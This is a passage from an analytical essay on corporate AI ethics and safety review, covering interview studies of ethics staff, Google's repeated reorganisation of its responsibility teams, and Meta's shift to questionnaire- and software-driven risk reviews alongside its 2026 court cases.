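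Engineers who feel powerless can also stop seeing ethics as their responsibility. The engineer who resigned said that after his clash over the insurance software, he tried not to get too involved in new jobs, so that he could leave more easily if someone asked him to do something unethical. A researcher who met him at his next company might well have concluded that he thought ethics was none of his business. A single interview may not show whether an engineer never felt responsible or has given up.

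Engineers may be held back by a lack of power or by the belief that harm is someone else's job. A company could find out which by giving them real authority, such as the right to pause a launch until a senior person has answered their objection. In the first case, some engineers will use that right. In the second, none will, and the company will also have to ask them directly to look for problems.

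### Reviewers who depend on goodwill

Many of the ethics staff in the three main interview studies lacked both time and authority, as engineers do, although review teams are supposed to have them.

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people at large companies with offices in California and observed meetings and workshops. Most of the 17 were "ethics owners", staff whose job was to make sure the rest of the company dealt with ethical problems. They disagreed about where in the company this job belonged, such as whether to report to the head of technology or the chief lawyer. Companies tended to place ethics in whatever gaps the existing departments left.

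Metcalf and colleagues found three beliefs in the industry that limited what ethics owners could propose. Many people thought talented engineers could handle any problem, technology could solve social problems, and the market would reward the best products. Ethics owners therefore do best to propose something that looks like ordinary engineering and requires few resources. A senior research leader said staff would ignore any process that got in their way without adding value, "because they don't have to".

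Metcalf and colleagues warn that such procedures create an "illusion of completion". Once a team has worked through a list, it may believe it has dealt with ethics. If so, developers can disown harm after the review as well as before it, and the completed paperwork can encourage this even in a company with no review team.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in late 2019 whose work at 19 organisations included responsible AI. Fourteen of them worked on it alone, and 11 did it outside their official jobs. Their organisations mostly acted when bad publicity or a regulator forced them to. One interviewee faced the question "Whose job is this?" when raising unfair algorithms.

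In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release, and their findings led the company to set up a full-time review team. These volunteers are an exception to the claim that developers left to themselves will not check their work. They were probably rare, since Rakova and colleagues looked specifically for people who did this kind of work.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom had worked mainly on AI ethics or a related field. Product teams were usually friendly to the ethics staff, but the staff generally could not order changes, and product managers had to meet launch dates. Some teams accepted a criticism but said they would not act on it. One interviewee very rarely used words like "fairness" and "ethics", and instead told teams she was there to help them make a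 better product.

Other teams saw the work as "somebody else's problem" and tried to give all of it to the ethics staff, even though the product team was the one that understood the model. This is the most direct evidence in these interviews that having reviewers lets developers hand off responsibility. However, it comes from reviewers describing developers, and nobody knows whether those teams would have done the work themselves if there had been no ethics staff.

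Ethics staff put more effort into the teams that welcomed them, and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or annoyed. This was sensible because the staff had little time and no authority, but the teams that most needed review may have been the least likely to get it.

Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six people are far too few to generalise from, but the other five could hardly have become less careful about ethics by relying on a team they had not heard of.

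Reviewers also put their careers at risk. One man left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He realised that if a problem appeared close to a launch, he would have to tell the team to stop, with nothing to protect him. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, made matters worse by breaking up the relationships that reviewers depended on.

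These accounts weaken the case for separate reviewers. Developers want to launch their own work, but a reviewer who needs a product manager's goodwill, and whose promotion may depend on the same launches, is not much freer to object. The unhappiest reviewers may have been the most willing to talk. But Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or their employers' legal advice, so some of the worst experiences may be missing.

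A few interviewees worked at companies with a more formal process. Every product needed an assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to approve any use identified as sensitive in the assessment. These interviewees mostly liked the arrangement. A reviewer at such a company does not have to persuade a team to attend a meeting, and hears about the product while it is still easy to change.

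### What had changed by 2026

Most of this research predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and companies have since hired many more people to work on AI safety and ethics. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry staff published up to August 2025 and found progress. In studies from 2019 to 2022, checks for unfairness typically depended on a motivated individual or followed a public scandal. From 2023 onwards, more interviewees described regular procedures and colleagues whose job was to carry them out.

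Later studies may give a better impression partly because they recruited people from these new jobs. Vaast, in a study that Deng and colleagues cite, avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. The interviewees thought the industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

Documentation seems to have gained status in some places. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets, which gives permanent staff a reason to write it themselves. Other recent studies still found that nobody was clearly responsible for documentation, or that staff feared it would become a box-ticking exercise. By 2025, what Widder and Nafus observed about model cards was still true in some places, but not everywhere.

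The reviewers' lack of power has changed less. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other development work. In a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues, fairness specialists had built their own testing procedures but often had time for only superficial tests. Deng and colleagues also describe severely understaffed teams and workers who burn out because they take on more than their formal roles. So many studies, by different people in different years, are unlikely to have all found the same complaint by accident. However, the number of papers doesn't show how many companies have the problem, since researchers may repeatedly interview people at the same few firms.

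The supply chain problem has become harder because more companies now build their products on another firm's general-purpose model. The firm that trains the model may not see the data of the people who use the final product, and the firm that builds the product may know little about how the model was made. A company that wants to check its system for bias may need data that only another company has. The translation engineer was talking about whose job it was when he said that someone further along would have to deal with bias. An engineer who says the same today may be right about who can run the test, but can still ask whether anyone has run it.

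Deng and colleagues found few studies of generative AI, and they call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Of the 161 papers they reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, which has an interest in how outsiders see the industry's progress, though they report many unflattering findings. Researchers are still much better at recording what staff find difficult than at testing which arrangement prevents harm.

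### A central team with advocates in each business unit

Many of these complaints suggest a mixed arrangement. A central team sets the rules and reviews the riskiest products, and each business unit has an advocate who knows its work and alerts the team to problems, much like a security champion. Rakova and colleagues cite research on corporate privacy by Bamberger and Mulligan, who similarly recommended that a company have a leading privacy professional whose concerns reach the board, and that it build up expertise inside its business units.

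The best argument for advocates is that a central team cannot review everything. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that small teams could not keep auditing all of its products. He had never consulted the company's fairness team, and said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics, however, had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. He was right about the number of products, but his own experience is a poor argument for relying on product teams alone.

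Suppose a central team has five reviewers, each of whom can thoroughly review one product a week for 50 weeks a year. The team can then do 250 reviews a year. If the company launches 1,000 products or features a year, a reviewer can spend about a day and a quarter on each. If advocates clear 750 ordinary launches, a reviewer can spend a full week on each of the other 250.

Advocates would also hear about products earlier. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that they had good experiences when teams consulted them during design, but that teams often came to them after training the model, when any large change would delay the launch.

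The arrangement could fail in several ways. If 4% of the 750 launches that the advocates clear are risky, 30 risky launches a year will go ahead without the central team seeing them. Some of those errors will be honest, but others may happen because the advocate reports to the manager who wants to launch. Colleagues may also leave ethics and safety to the advocate and stop treating them as their own responsibility, which would repeat on a smaller scale the problem the company wanted to prevent. And if the role is unpaid work on top of an ordinary job, as it was for many of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, it will depend on how much spare time one person has.

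A company may also keep the advocates and drop the central team. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) describes how Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams and defended the decision by saying that members of the central team had moved into product teams. There are good reasons to put specialists close to developers, but without a central team, an advocate whose manager overrules them has no one outside the product team to turn to, and nobody is in a position to notice that two units have made the same mistake.

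Much therefore depends on what an advocate can do when a manager disagrees. One recommendation from a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine learning conference was to let people at several levels of a company veto a product. A milder version would let an advocate pause a launch until the central team has examined it. The advocate would only have to persuade the central team that there was something to examine, even if their own manager still disagreed. Some pauses would prove unnecessary, and managers would resent them.

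Deng and colleagues similarly recommend that companies name who is responsible for the outcome, employ dedicated staff and give them a way to escalate concerns. They add that nobody has worked out how a startup could afford this. A startup with 15 employees has no business units, and its only advocate for this work may also have to finish the product on a tight deadline.

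## Google: a review function moved between compliance, research and public policy

Since 2018, Google's reviewers have worked in a compliance office, a department that fights abuse of Google's services, the laboratory that builds its models, and the division that lobbies governments. The moves involved three groups of staff with similar names.

| When | Who moved | Where to | Google's stated reason |
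|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation, which reviewed projects across the company | Office of Compliance and Integrity, in global affairs | More centralised governance |
| January 2024 | Most of Responsible Innovation | Trust and Safety | To strengthen the work and expand it |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams from Google Research | Google DeepMind | To be closer to where models are built |
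| September 2026 | AI Responsibility, which tests models and studies their effects on users | Global affairs | To bring responsibility teams closer together |

### Reviews under the AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018. Under the first principle, reprinted in Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), the company would weigh social and economic factors and go ahead with a project where it believed the likely benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Jen Gennai helped write the principles and then founded the Responsible Innovation team to apply them, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*.

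By December 2018, Google had three levels of review. The Responsible Innovation team, which included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, made the first assessment. Reviewers considered a project's best and worst possible outcomes, how likely each was, and how many people it would affect and how seriously. Senior experts from across the company advised on the technology and its uses. A council of senior executives decided the hardest cases and those that affected several products.

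Google completed more than 100 reviews in the first six months and found that most projects already fitted the principles. One exception was a project to train a model to read lips. The researchers had to state clearly how the model could assist people and which of its limitations made misuse less likely. By Google's account, the review changed the description of the research more than the model itself. Reviewers had a larger effect on a general-purpose face recognition service, which Google decided not to offer until it had worked through the policy questions. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) says the company made this decision "despite potential business opportunities".

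The cloud business had its own committees, and the clearest case of a blocked project comes from one of them. In September 2020, a financial firm wanted Google's help to build a model that would decide whom to lend money to. Google expected such credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters story, reports that Lemonaid, a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, voted unanimously against the deal because a model that learned from past lending could repeat past discrimination.

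Lemonaid had already rejected three similar proposals within a year, according to Claims Journal (2021). Tracy Pizzo Frey, who ran responsible AI at Google Cloud, and her counterpart in sales both wanted a general ruling. The committee then adopted a policy of refusing every deal about creditworthiness until research on unfair bias had advanced enough. A sales manager has reason to want such a rule, since it saves months of work on deals that the committee would reject anyway.

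The executives' council could also stop products. In 2020 it held back new services for reading emotions, partly because people in different cultures associate facial expressions with different feelings. A second cloud committee, Iced Tea, then re-examined a service that Google had been selling since 2015, which sorted photos of faces into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise.

Lemonaid's decision is good evidence that reviewers can work inside a business and still turn down its customers. It was also a fairly easy decision, because Google had not yet built the product and was not rushing to match a rival's launch. Reuters learned of these vetoes from the companies' own ethics chiefs, who had little reason to mention the cases they lost.

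Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that truly independent and transparent company committees might be better than any other solution, but that expecting them was not realistic. In March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs and chief legal officer, had announced an external council to review the company's AI projects, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019). Google dissolved it about ten days later, according to TechRadar's *Google dissolves AI ethics council*.

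### Compliance and the launch of Bard

Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reports that the company had expanded Responsible Innovation and moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity. A compliance office deals with the whole company and has no AI product of its own to launch. Under the three lines of defence model, the move put the reviewers in the second line, with the staff who challenge those who create a risk.

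The team soon had to review Bard, a chatbot that Google's leaders badly wanted. In December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the leaders declared a "code red". Canadian HR Reporter's *Google workers question ethics of Bard chatbot* summarises what Bloomberg learned from employees about Bard. Gennai told the reviewers that they might have to compromise to speed up the launch. They later submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard could cause harm and was not ready, but Gennai overruled it. One employee said that leaders expected the public to forgive a product's faults as long as Google called it an experiment.

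InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a "Pathological Liar"* reports that Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone but belonged to senior leaders in several groups. Bloomberg also reported that Google had told ethics staff "not to get in the way" of its generative AI tools, according to 9to5Google. A Google spokesperson responded that the company was still investing in the teams that applied its principles.

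Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and may have been unhappy with the outcome. But Gennai's reply addressed who made the decision and did not dispute that the reviewers had objected. It also makes the decision a good example of the problem of many hands. The reviewers judged the product unready, their own head overruled them, and unnamed leaders elsewhere shared responsibility for overruling them. An outsider could not have told who had the final say over Bard.

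The reviewers' place in the company seems to have mattered less than how much its leaders wanted the product. Lemonaid's refusal held even though the group was part of the business that would have earned the money, while Responsible Innovation's objection failed even though that team worked in a compliance office, farther from the developers.

### The split of January 2024

Responsible Innovation carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, according to BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*. In January 2024 Gennai suddenly left the team, as did Sara Tangdall, its lead specialist on the ethics of the principles. Google then moved about 90% of the team's roughly 30 people to Trust and Safety and left the rest where they were. Google had hundreds of other people working on AI oversight, but BTW Media describes this team as the most prominent, with a remit covering all of Google's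 main services.

Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said that the change would bring responsible AI into an established safety programme, strengthening it and extending its reach. He would not say who would now carry out the reviews. If 30 people share 500 reviews a year, each has about 15 working days per review, whereas three people would have a day and a half. Google presumably did not intend the three to do all the reviews, so some had to pass to people in another department, and that kind of handover often leaves it unclear who is responsible.

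Trust and Safety staff mostly look for people who abuse Google's services, such as fraudsters, whereas Responsible Innovation had asked whether Google itself should offer a product, and to whom. Trust and Safety may therefore be slower to ask whether a lending model is a bad idea even when everyone uses it as intended. But it has many more people, and it sees what happens after a launch, unlike a team that reviews proposals.

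The department's standing rose. Its vice president, Laurie Richardson, signed Google's *AI Responsibility 2024 Update* (2024), the successor to the reports on the AI Principles.

### Closer to where the models are built

The staff who moved in April 2024 were a different group, from Google Research's own responsible AI teams, which studied problems such as bias and also worked on products. Grant and Bass (2021) report in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* that Google put responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, in 2021 to try to stabilise them.

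Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in a note to staff, *Building for our AI future*, that the responsibility teams in Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety, where Google was spending more on testing. Pichai expected the two changes to clarify who was responsible at each stage and to help information pass between model builders, product builders and users.

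Google had just paused a Gemini feature that produced historically inaccurate pictures, sometimes replacing white people with people of other races, as Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* recalls. Testing had missed the problem, and specialists working beside the developers might have caught it earlier. Pichai did not give this as the reason for the move, though. A more ordinary reason was that the same note moved all of the company's large-scale model building from Research to DeepMind, so specialists who stayed in Research would have been in a different division from the developers they worked with.

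According to The Next Web (2023), DeepMind already had an internal committee of researchers, engineers, ethicists, and specialists in safety, security and policy that met regularly to discuss projects. Google DeepMind's job advertisement for an *Emerging Impacts Manager* lists presenting assessments of projects to a responsibility and safety council among the duties.

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), by February 2026 models needed formal approval from DeepMind's Launch Review forum before release, and separate reviews covered the applications Google built on them. Staff first tested whether a model had reached a "critical capability level", a point at which it could help cause severe harm unless Google added protections. Google also gave outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, early access to its Gemini 3 model.

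Asked about biological weapons in July 2026, Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that if a model reached a critical level without the right protections, "then we would not be launching" (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). She said that no model had reached that point, and cited tests that Google runs throughout development. Testers can run such tests only if developers give them unfinished models, which is the best argument for putting testers and developers in the same division.

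### The transfer to global affairs

A month later, Google decided to move King's team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that runs its lobbying and public policy and that had contained Responsible Innovation until 2024. The move was planned for early September. *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal had seen the internal email. The team, of about 90 people, tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically.

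Staff told their managers that the move would make their research less independent. They also expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing. This worried them because researchers who do not know what developers are working on may not know which questions to ask, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Some staff also feared they would be worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Several asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

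Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety, and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would give them more influence over models and products. King gave more specific assurances, which Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* for the Russian technology site iXBT. The team would keep its area of work, headcount, access to DeepMind and computing resources, and Google would continue to support it in publishing research.

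DeepMind's safety teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security were to stay, according to *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, a short Daily News digest that cites no source for this. DeepMind has also had a separate AGI Safety & Alignment team, whose leader appears in a listing by the research organisation FAR.AI, *AGI Safety & Alignment Team Lead*. That team presumably counts as working on model behaviour. If so, Google kept the people who try to make Gemini behave safely beside its developers and moved many of those who test whether it is dangerous.

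This division of work is defensible, because staff who train a model to be safe are developers themselves and need to be close to it, whereas testers may judge it more freely from outside. But Google's stated aim was to bring responsibility teams closer to one another, while in 2024 it had been to bring them closer to the models. A team cannot always be close to both, and Google has not explained why being close to other responsibility teams had become more important.

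### Independence from whom

A reviewer has to find a problem and then insist on a solution, even if it delays the launch. Working close to developers makes problems easier to find but can make it harder to insist on solutions, as it can for embedded specialists. Reviewers who work further away can insist more easily, but they have more trouble finding the problems.

Suppose a model has 100 serious problems. Reviewers inside the laboratory find 80 and press developers to address 60% of those, or 48. Reviewers in a separate department find 50 and press developers to address 90%, or 45. The totals in this hypothetical example are close, so a company could reasonably choose either arrangement, and moving a team back and forth may achieve very little.

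The staff complained that they would lose on both counts. If global affairs also discourages bad news, reviewers there might find 50 problems but press only 60% of them, leaving developers to deal with 30. Whether this happens depends on what the policy department wants.

Some of global affairs' interests favour careful review. It does not build Gemini, so its managers have no launch date of their own to meet. That mattered more than usual in the summer of 2026. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* announced in August that Demis Hassabis would stop running DeepMind day to day. Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over, oversee Gemini's development and report to Pichai. In the same message, Pichai wrote that "we have to continue to move fast". Testers who stayed at DeepMind would have worked in a division under heavy pressure to release models. Policy staff also have to answer governments' questions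 about dangerous capabilities, and they would be embarrassed if a model they had called safe turned out not to be.

But lobbyists need to present the company's products favorably. Suppose the team finds that long conversations with a chatbot make some teenagers more anxious, just as its new colleagues are trying to persuade a legislature not to regulate chatbots for children. Publishing the result would help those who want regulation. A manager could ask for one more study, or suggest a different topic next year, without suppressing the result outright. A developer who dislikes a finding can at least try to fix the model, but a lobbyist has a reason to keep the finding from being published.

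I think the staff were right that a policy department is a poor place for independent review. Reviewers there can be independent of the people who build the model, but they then depend on people whose job is to defend it. A head of global affairs could still be the separate risk executive that the EU code of practice calls for, because the code separates oversight from development but not from lobbying.

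A better arrangement could give reviewers a written right to see models during training, whichever division they belong to, and have them report to an executive who neither launches products nor lobbies. In the invented example, reviewers who find 80 problems and press 90% of them would make developers deal with 72. King's promise of continued access covers part of this, but it doesn't give reviewers a right to access, and the developers' managers may come to see requests from another division as an interruption. Developers may also find it easier to treat dangerous capabilities as global affairs' responsibility.

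Who sits on the Launch Review forum also matters. In February 2026 the forum belonged to DeepMind. If it still does, and the testers have no vote there, managers in a division the testers no longer belong to now decide what to do with their results.

The press reports date from late August, before the transfer took effect, so they describe what staff feared and what Google promised. Google could settle much of the argument by publishing how long before each launch the team first gets to test a model, for both the year before the move and the year after. Outsiders can check another of King's assurances by watching whether the team keeps publishing research that is awkward for Google.

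## Meta: risk review by questionnaire and software

Google moved its reviewers between departments but kept them as separate groups. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, broke up two such groups in 2022 and 2023. In 2025 it began letting product teams launch most changes without a human reviewer if they filled in a questionnaire and met the conditions that software generated from their answers.

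### Two teams closed

Meta's Responsible Innovation team consisted of dozens of engineers, ethicists and other staff who looked for long-term problems with the company's products. It helped decide not to let users of Facebook's dating service filter people by race. When Meta closed the team in 2022, a spokesperson said that separate teams for specific issues would work better than one team for many. According to Sinclair's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*, Meta expected most members to stay at the company in other jobs but did not guarantee those jobs. The team's former head, Zvika Krieger, said the chief technology officer, Michael Schroepfer, had particularly supported it. Schroepfer had announced his departure in 2021, so the team may have had no strong ally left.

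In 2023 Meta also broke up its Responsible AI team, moving some members to the group that builds generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said the move would "bring the staff closer to the development of core products and technologies", and Google gave much the same reason for its own change a few months later. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* cites reports that the team had little autonomy and that an earlier reorganisation had left little of it. If so, Meta lost less independent review than the closure suggests. The people who moved could have become useful embedded specialists, depending on how much time their new managers gave them for responsible AI work.

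### Human reviewers and the Federal Trade Commission

Staff outside both teams ran Meta's routine reviews. For years, they checked whether new features could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. An update could not go out to users until these reviewers approved it, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the US broadcaster NPR.

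US law was part of the reason. In 2012 the company reached an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, about how it handled personal data. Current and former employees told NPR that this agreement had made privacy reviews compulsory. In 2019 the company paid $5 billion for violating it. According to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, the new settlement set strict requirements for privacy controls and for independent audits every other year until 2039. The 2019 order also requires the company to review every new or modified product for privacy before launch and to document its decisions.

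The number of Meta staff who worked mainly on privacy rose from a few hundred at the end of 2019 to more than 3,000 at the end of 2023, according to the company's *Privacy progress update*. A later version of the update puts the cost of the programme since 2019 at more than $8 billion. The FTC settlements deal with personal data, so they left Meta freer to change how it reviewed misinformation or harm to minors.

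### Instant decisions

In May 2025 NPR, citing internal documents, reported that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team confirms that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for Meta's products, told staff that the aim was "empowering product teams".

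Suppose an Instagram team builds a feature that suggests people to follow based on where they take their photos. Using location data is a familiar privacy risk, but the feature could also introduce an adult stranger to a 14-year-old who posts from the same park every afternoon.

Under the older system, the team described the feature and reviewers decided how risky it was. A reviewer who had seen adults misuse friend suggestions would probably ask about teenagers, and could block the launch until the team excluded them, even if the team objected.

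Under the new system, the team answers that the feature uses location data and is not aimed at children. The software requires the team to delete the data when users ask and to let them switch the suggestions off. The team does both, confirms it and launches. If the questionnaire includes a question about whether adults could use the feature to find minors, the software can require the team to exclude teenagers. It will do so every time, whereas a tired reviewer might forget. Without that question, everyone may overlook the risk to the 14-year-old.

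| Decision | Human review | Questionnaire and software |
|---|---|---|
| How risky is the feature? | Reviewers | Software, from the team's answers and rules that staff wrote earlier |
| What must the team change? | Reviewers | Software |
| Does a person need to look at it? | Always | Product team, or the software if it flags a problem |
| Has the team met the conditions? | Reviewers, before they approve it | Product team |

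In most cases, then, the risk level depends on rules written months earlier by people who have never seen the feature, and on answers from a product team that may never have seen a case of the harm.

### Staff objections and Meta's reply

Krieger, who had left Meta in 2022, objected that most engineers and product managers "are not privacy experts" and that Meta does not judge them mainly on privacy. Meta judges product teams on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

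A former executive expected more products to launch with less scrutiny and opposition, and expected Meta to prevent fewer problems before they did harm. Another former employee thought the extra speed might be self-defeating, because outsiders examine each new Meta product and regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously. An employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible".

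Some of these critics had a professional stake in human review. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, was more favourable. She thought that Meta would need to use more AI if it wanted both speed and quality, but that people still had to check the systems.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled new and complex issues, and that it audited the decisions its software made. In IAPP's *Meta's risk evolution* (2025), a June broadcast for privacy professionals, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, said, "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." But IAPP reports that he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. He said people write the rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and the software applies them. A case goes to a person if the software flags an issue or no rule covers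 it.

Sherman and the critics seem to agree on most of the facts. Sherman is right that a person decided products must delete data on request. But in the Instagram example, the software treated the feature as safe for teenagers because none of the questionnaire answers matched a rule, and no person made that judgment.

Meta's statement that it automates only low-risk decisions isn't much comfort, because someone has to recognise a risk before rating it high or low, and Meta now relies on the questionnaire for much of this. The decisions it automates may also involve sensitive subjects. NPR's documents showed that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Sherman said the new process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. Meta's description could still be accurate, since each of these areas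 has some routine decisions.

In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (2025), Calli Schroeder and Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, object to the use of AI itself. They argue that AI reproduces patterns from its training data, so a system that learned from Meta's past approvals would approve similar products and miss new risks. The objection is weaker against software that applies written rules, though rules based on old cases can miss new risks too.

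They also cite an internal Meta document that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist had approved it. The example is damning, but it also counts against relying on human approval, because the people who approved the rule had the right expertise.

Meta's audits could find some of the software's mistakes. According to a later version of Meta's *Privacy progress update*, the company reviews about 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. If software decides 90% of them, it makes 1,620 decisions a month. Suppose 2% of those, or about 32, involve a serious problem that the rules miss, and auditors re-examine one decision in 20. They would probably catch one or two of these problems. Catching even one could be valuable, because staff can correct the rule for every later product,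 whereas correcting one human reviewer does not correct the others. But about 30 flawed products would still go ahead that month.

Users in the European Union may notice less change. Meta said in an internal announcement that its European headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions and oversight for products and data in the EU. NPR notes that EU law requires Meta to police its platforms more strictly. If European reviewers often object to features that the software has cleared elsewhere, Meta will have evidence that its rules miss some risks.

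### Fewer reviewers and more automation

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk and privacy teams. Most of those laid off had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), which relays a New York Times report. Protti told staff that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes", so the company needed fewer people in some roles. He called the cuts a "natural next step", according to People Matters.

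A hundred people is about 3% of Meta's privacy staff of 3,000. They could be a large share of the people who reviewed products, but Meta has not published that number. Radical Compliance thought it plausible that the company had simply improved a messy process after years of rapid growth, and pointed out that consistent, automated processes need not involve AI.

By March 2026 Meta was using AI in its risk reviews. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) wrote that experts had often spent hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start. AI now fills in much of the paperwork and scans product proposals and code for problems. In most cases it does a "first pass" while experts check for accuracy and concentrate on new and serious issues. Protti wanted manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". He gave no error rates for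 the manual or the AI-assisted process, and did not say whether experts check every case before launch or only a sample.

Scanning the code is an improvement on a questionnaire alone, because a scanner may find the line that reads location data even if the Instagram team forgets to mention it. Filling in the form automatically is more doubtful. A developer who has to explain what a feature does with location data must think about it at least briefly, but one who receives a completed form can agree with it without checking it.

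### The 2026 court cases

Two states' worth of evidence would be needed to compare the systems, and the lawsuits of 2026 do not provide it.

The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) reports that the state sued in December 2023, over a year before Meta automated its reviews, so automation cannot explain the conduct that prompted the suit. The state accused Meta of presenting its platforms as safe for children despite repeated warnings from its own employees. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of consumer protection law, which led to a $375 million penalty. A judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million towards young people's mental health and to make changes under five years of court supervision.

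A former Facebook safety executive testified at the trial that proposals for safety improvements met growing resistance and onerous approvals, and that colleagues outside safety "whittled down" the proposals' effectiveness (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Gave Short Shrift To Safety Efforts, Ex-Exec Testifies*). This is one person's account, but it describes approvals that held back safety measures instead of risky products. Human review protects users only if the people who want a safer product can get their proposals approved.

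New Mexico also wanted a monitor inside Meta with the power to investigate its internal systems, take confidential reports from employees and publish findings (Fortune, 2026). A Meta compliance executive testified that a monitor would only slow down new child-safety features (Salvatore, *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told*, 2026). The judge was wary of creating what he called a "new governmental mechanism" (News From The States). The state's list of the resulting reforms includes public compliance reports to the court twice a year, but no monitor.

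In August 2026 Meta settled similar claims by 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for about $17 billion, without admitting wrongdoing (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026). *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes an outside auditor with access to Meta's staff, systems and internal documents. The auditor can take concerns straight to a committee of state attorneys general, and Meta must write a plan to correct any material weakness. Meta does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations, and the public will probably not see the reports. The auditor checks the changes Meta agreed to, such as limits on teenagers' use at night, so Meta would still be the main reviewer of a new feature like the photo suggestions.

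A second New Mexico case led to a $25 billion penalty in October 2026, which Meta was expected to appeal. According to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion for deceiving users about privacy* (2026), the case concerned what Meta had told the public about privacy and content moderation around the time of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data from millions of Facebook profiles. The penalty is about three times what Meta says it has spent on its privacy programme since 2019, but it came almost a decade after the leak, according to Claims Journal's *Meta to Pay Historic $25 Billion in New Mexico Deception Case* (2026). A penalty this late gives a company's leaders a reason to fund careful review, but it does little to influence a product manager whose next evaluation is in six months.

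### Responsibility or a form

Meta's developers must now meet the software's conditions, and they are answerable if they wrongly confirm that they have. They can launch most changes without asking permission, but they have gained no comparable power to delay a launch that their own manager wants.

Microsoft asked more of its developers, who had to work out for themselves how someone could attack their software before a separate team reviewed it. At Meta, software identifies the risks. Developers mainly have to judge whether a feature is unusual enough to need a human reviewer, and their deadline gives them a reason to say no. If people relax when they expect someone else to check their work, replacing the human reviewer with software may not make developers more careful, because they still expect a check.

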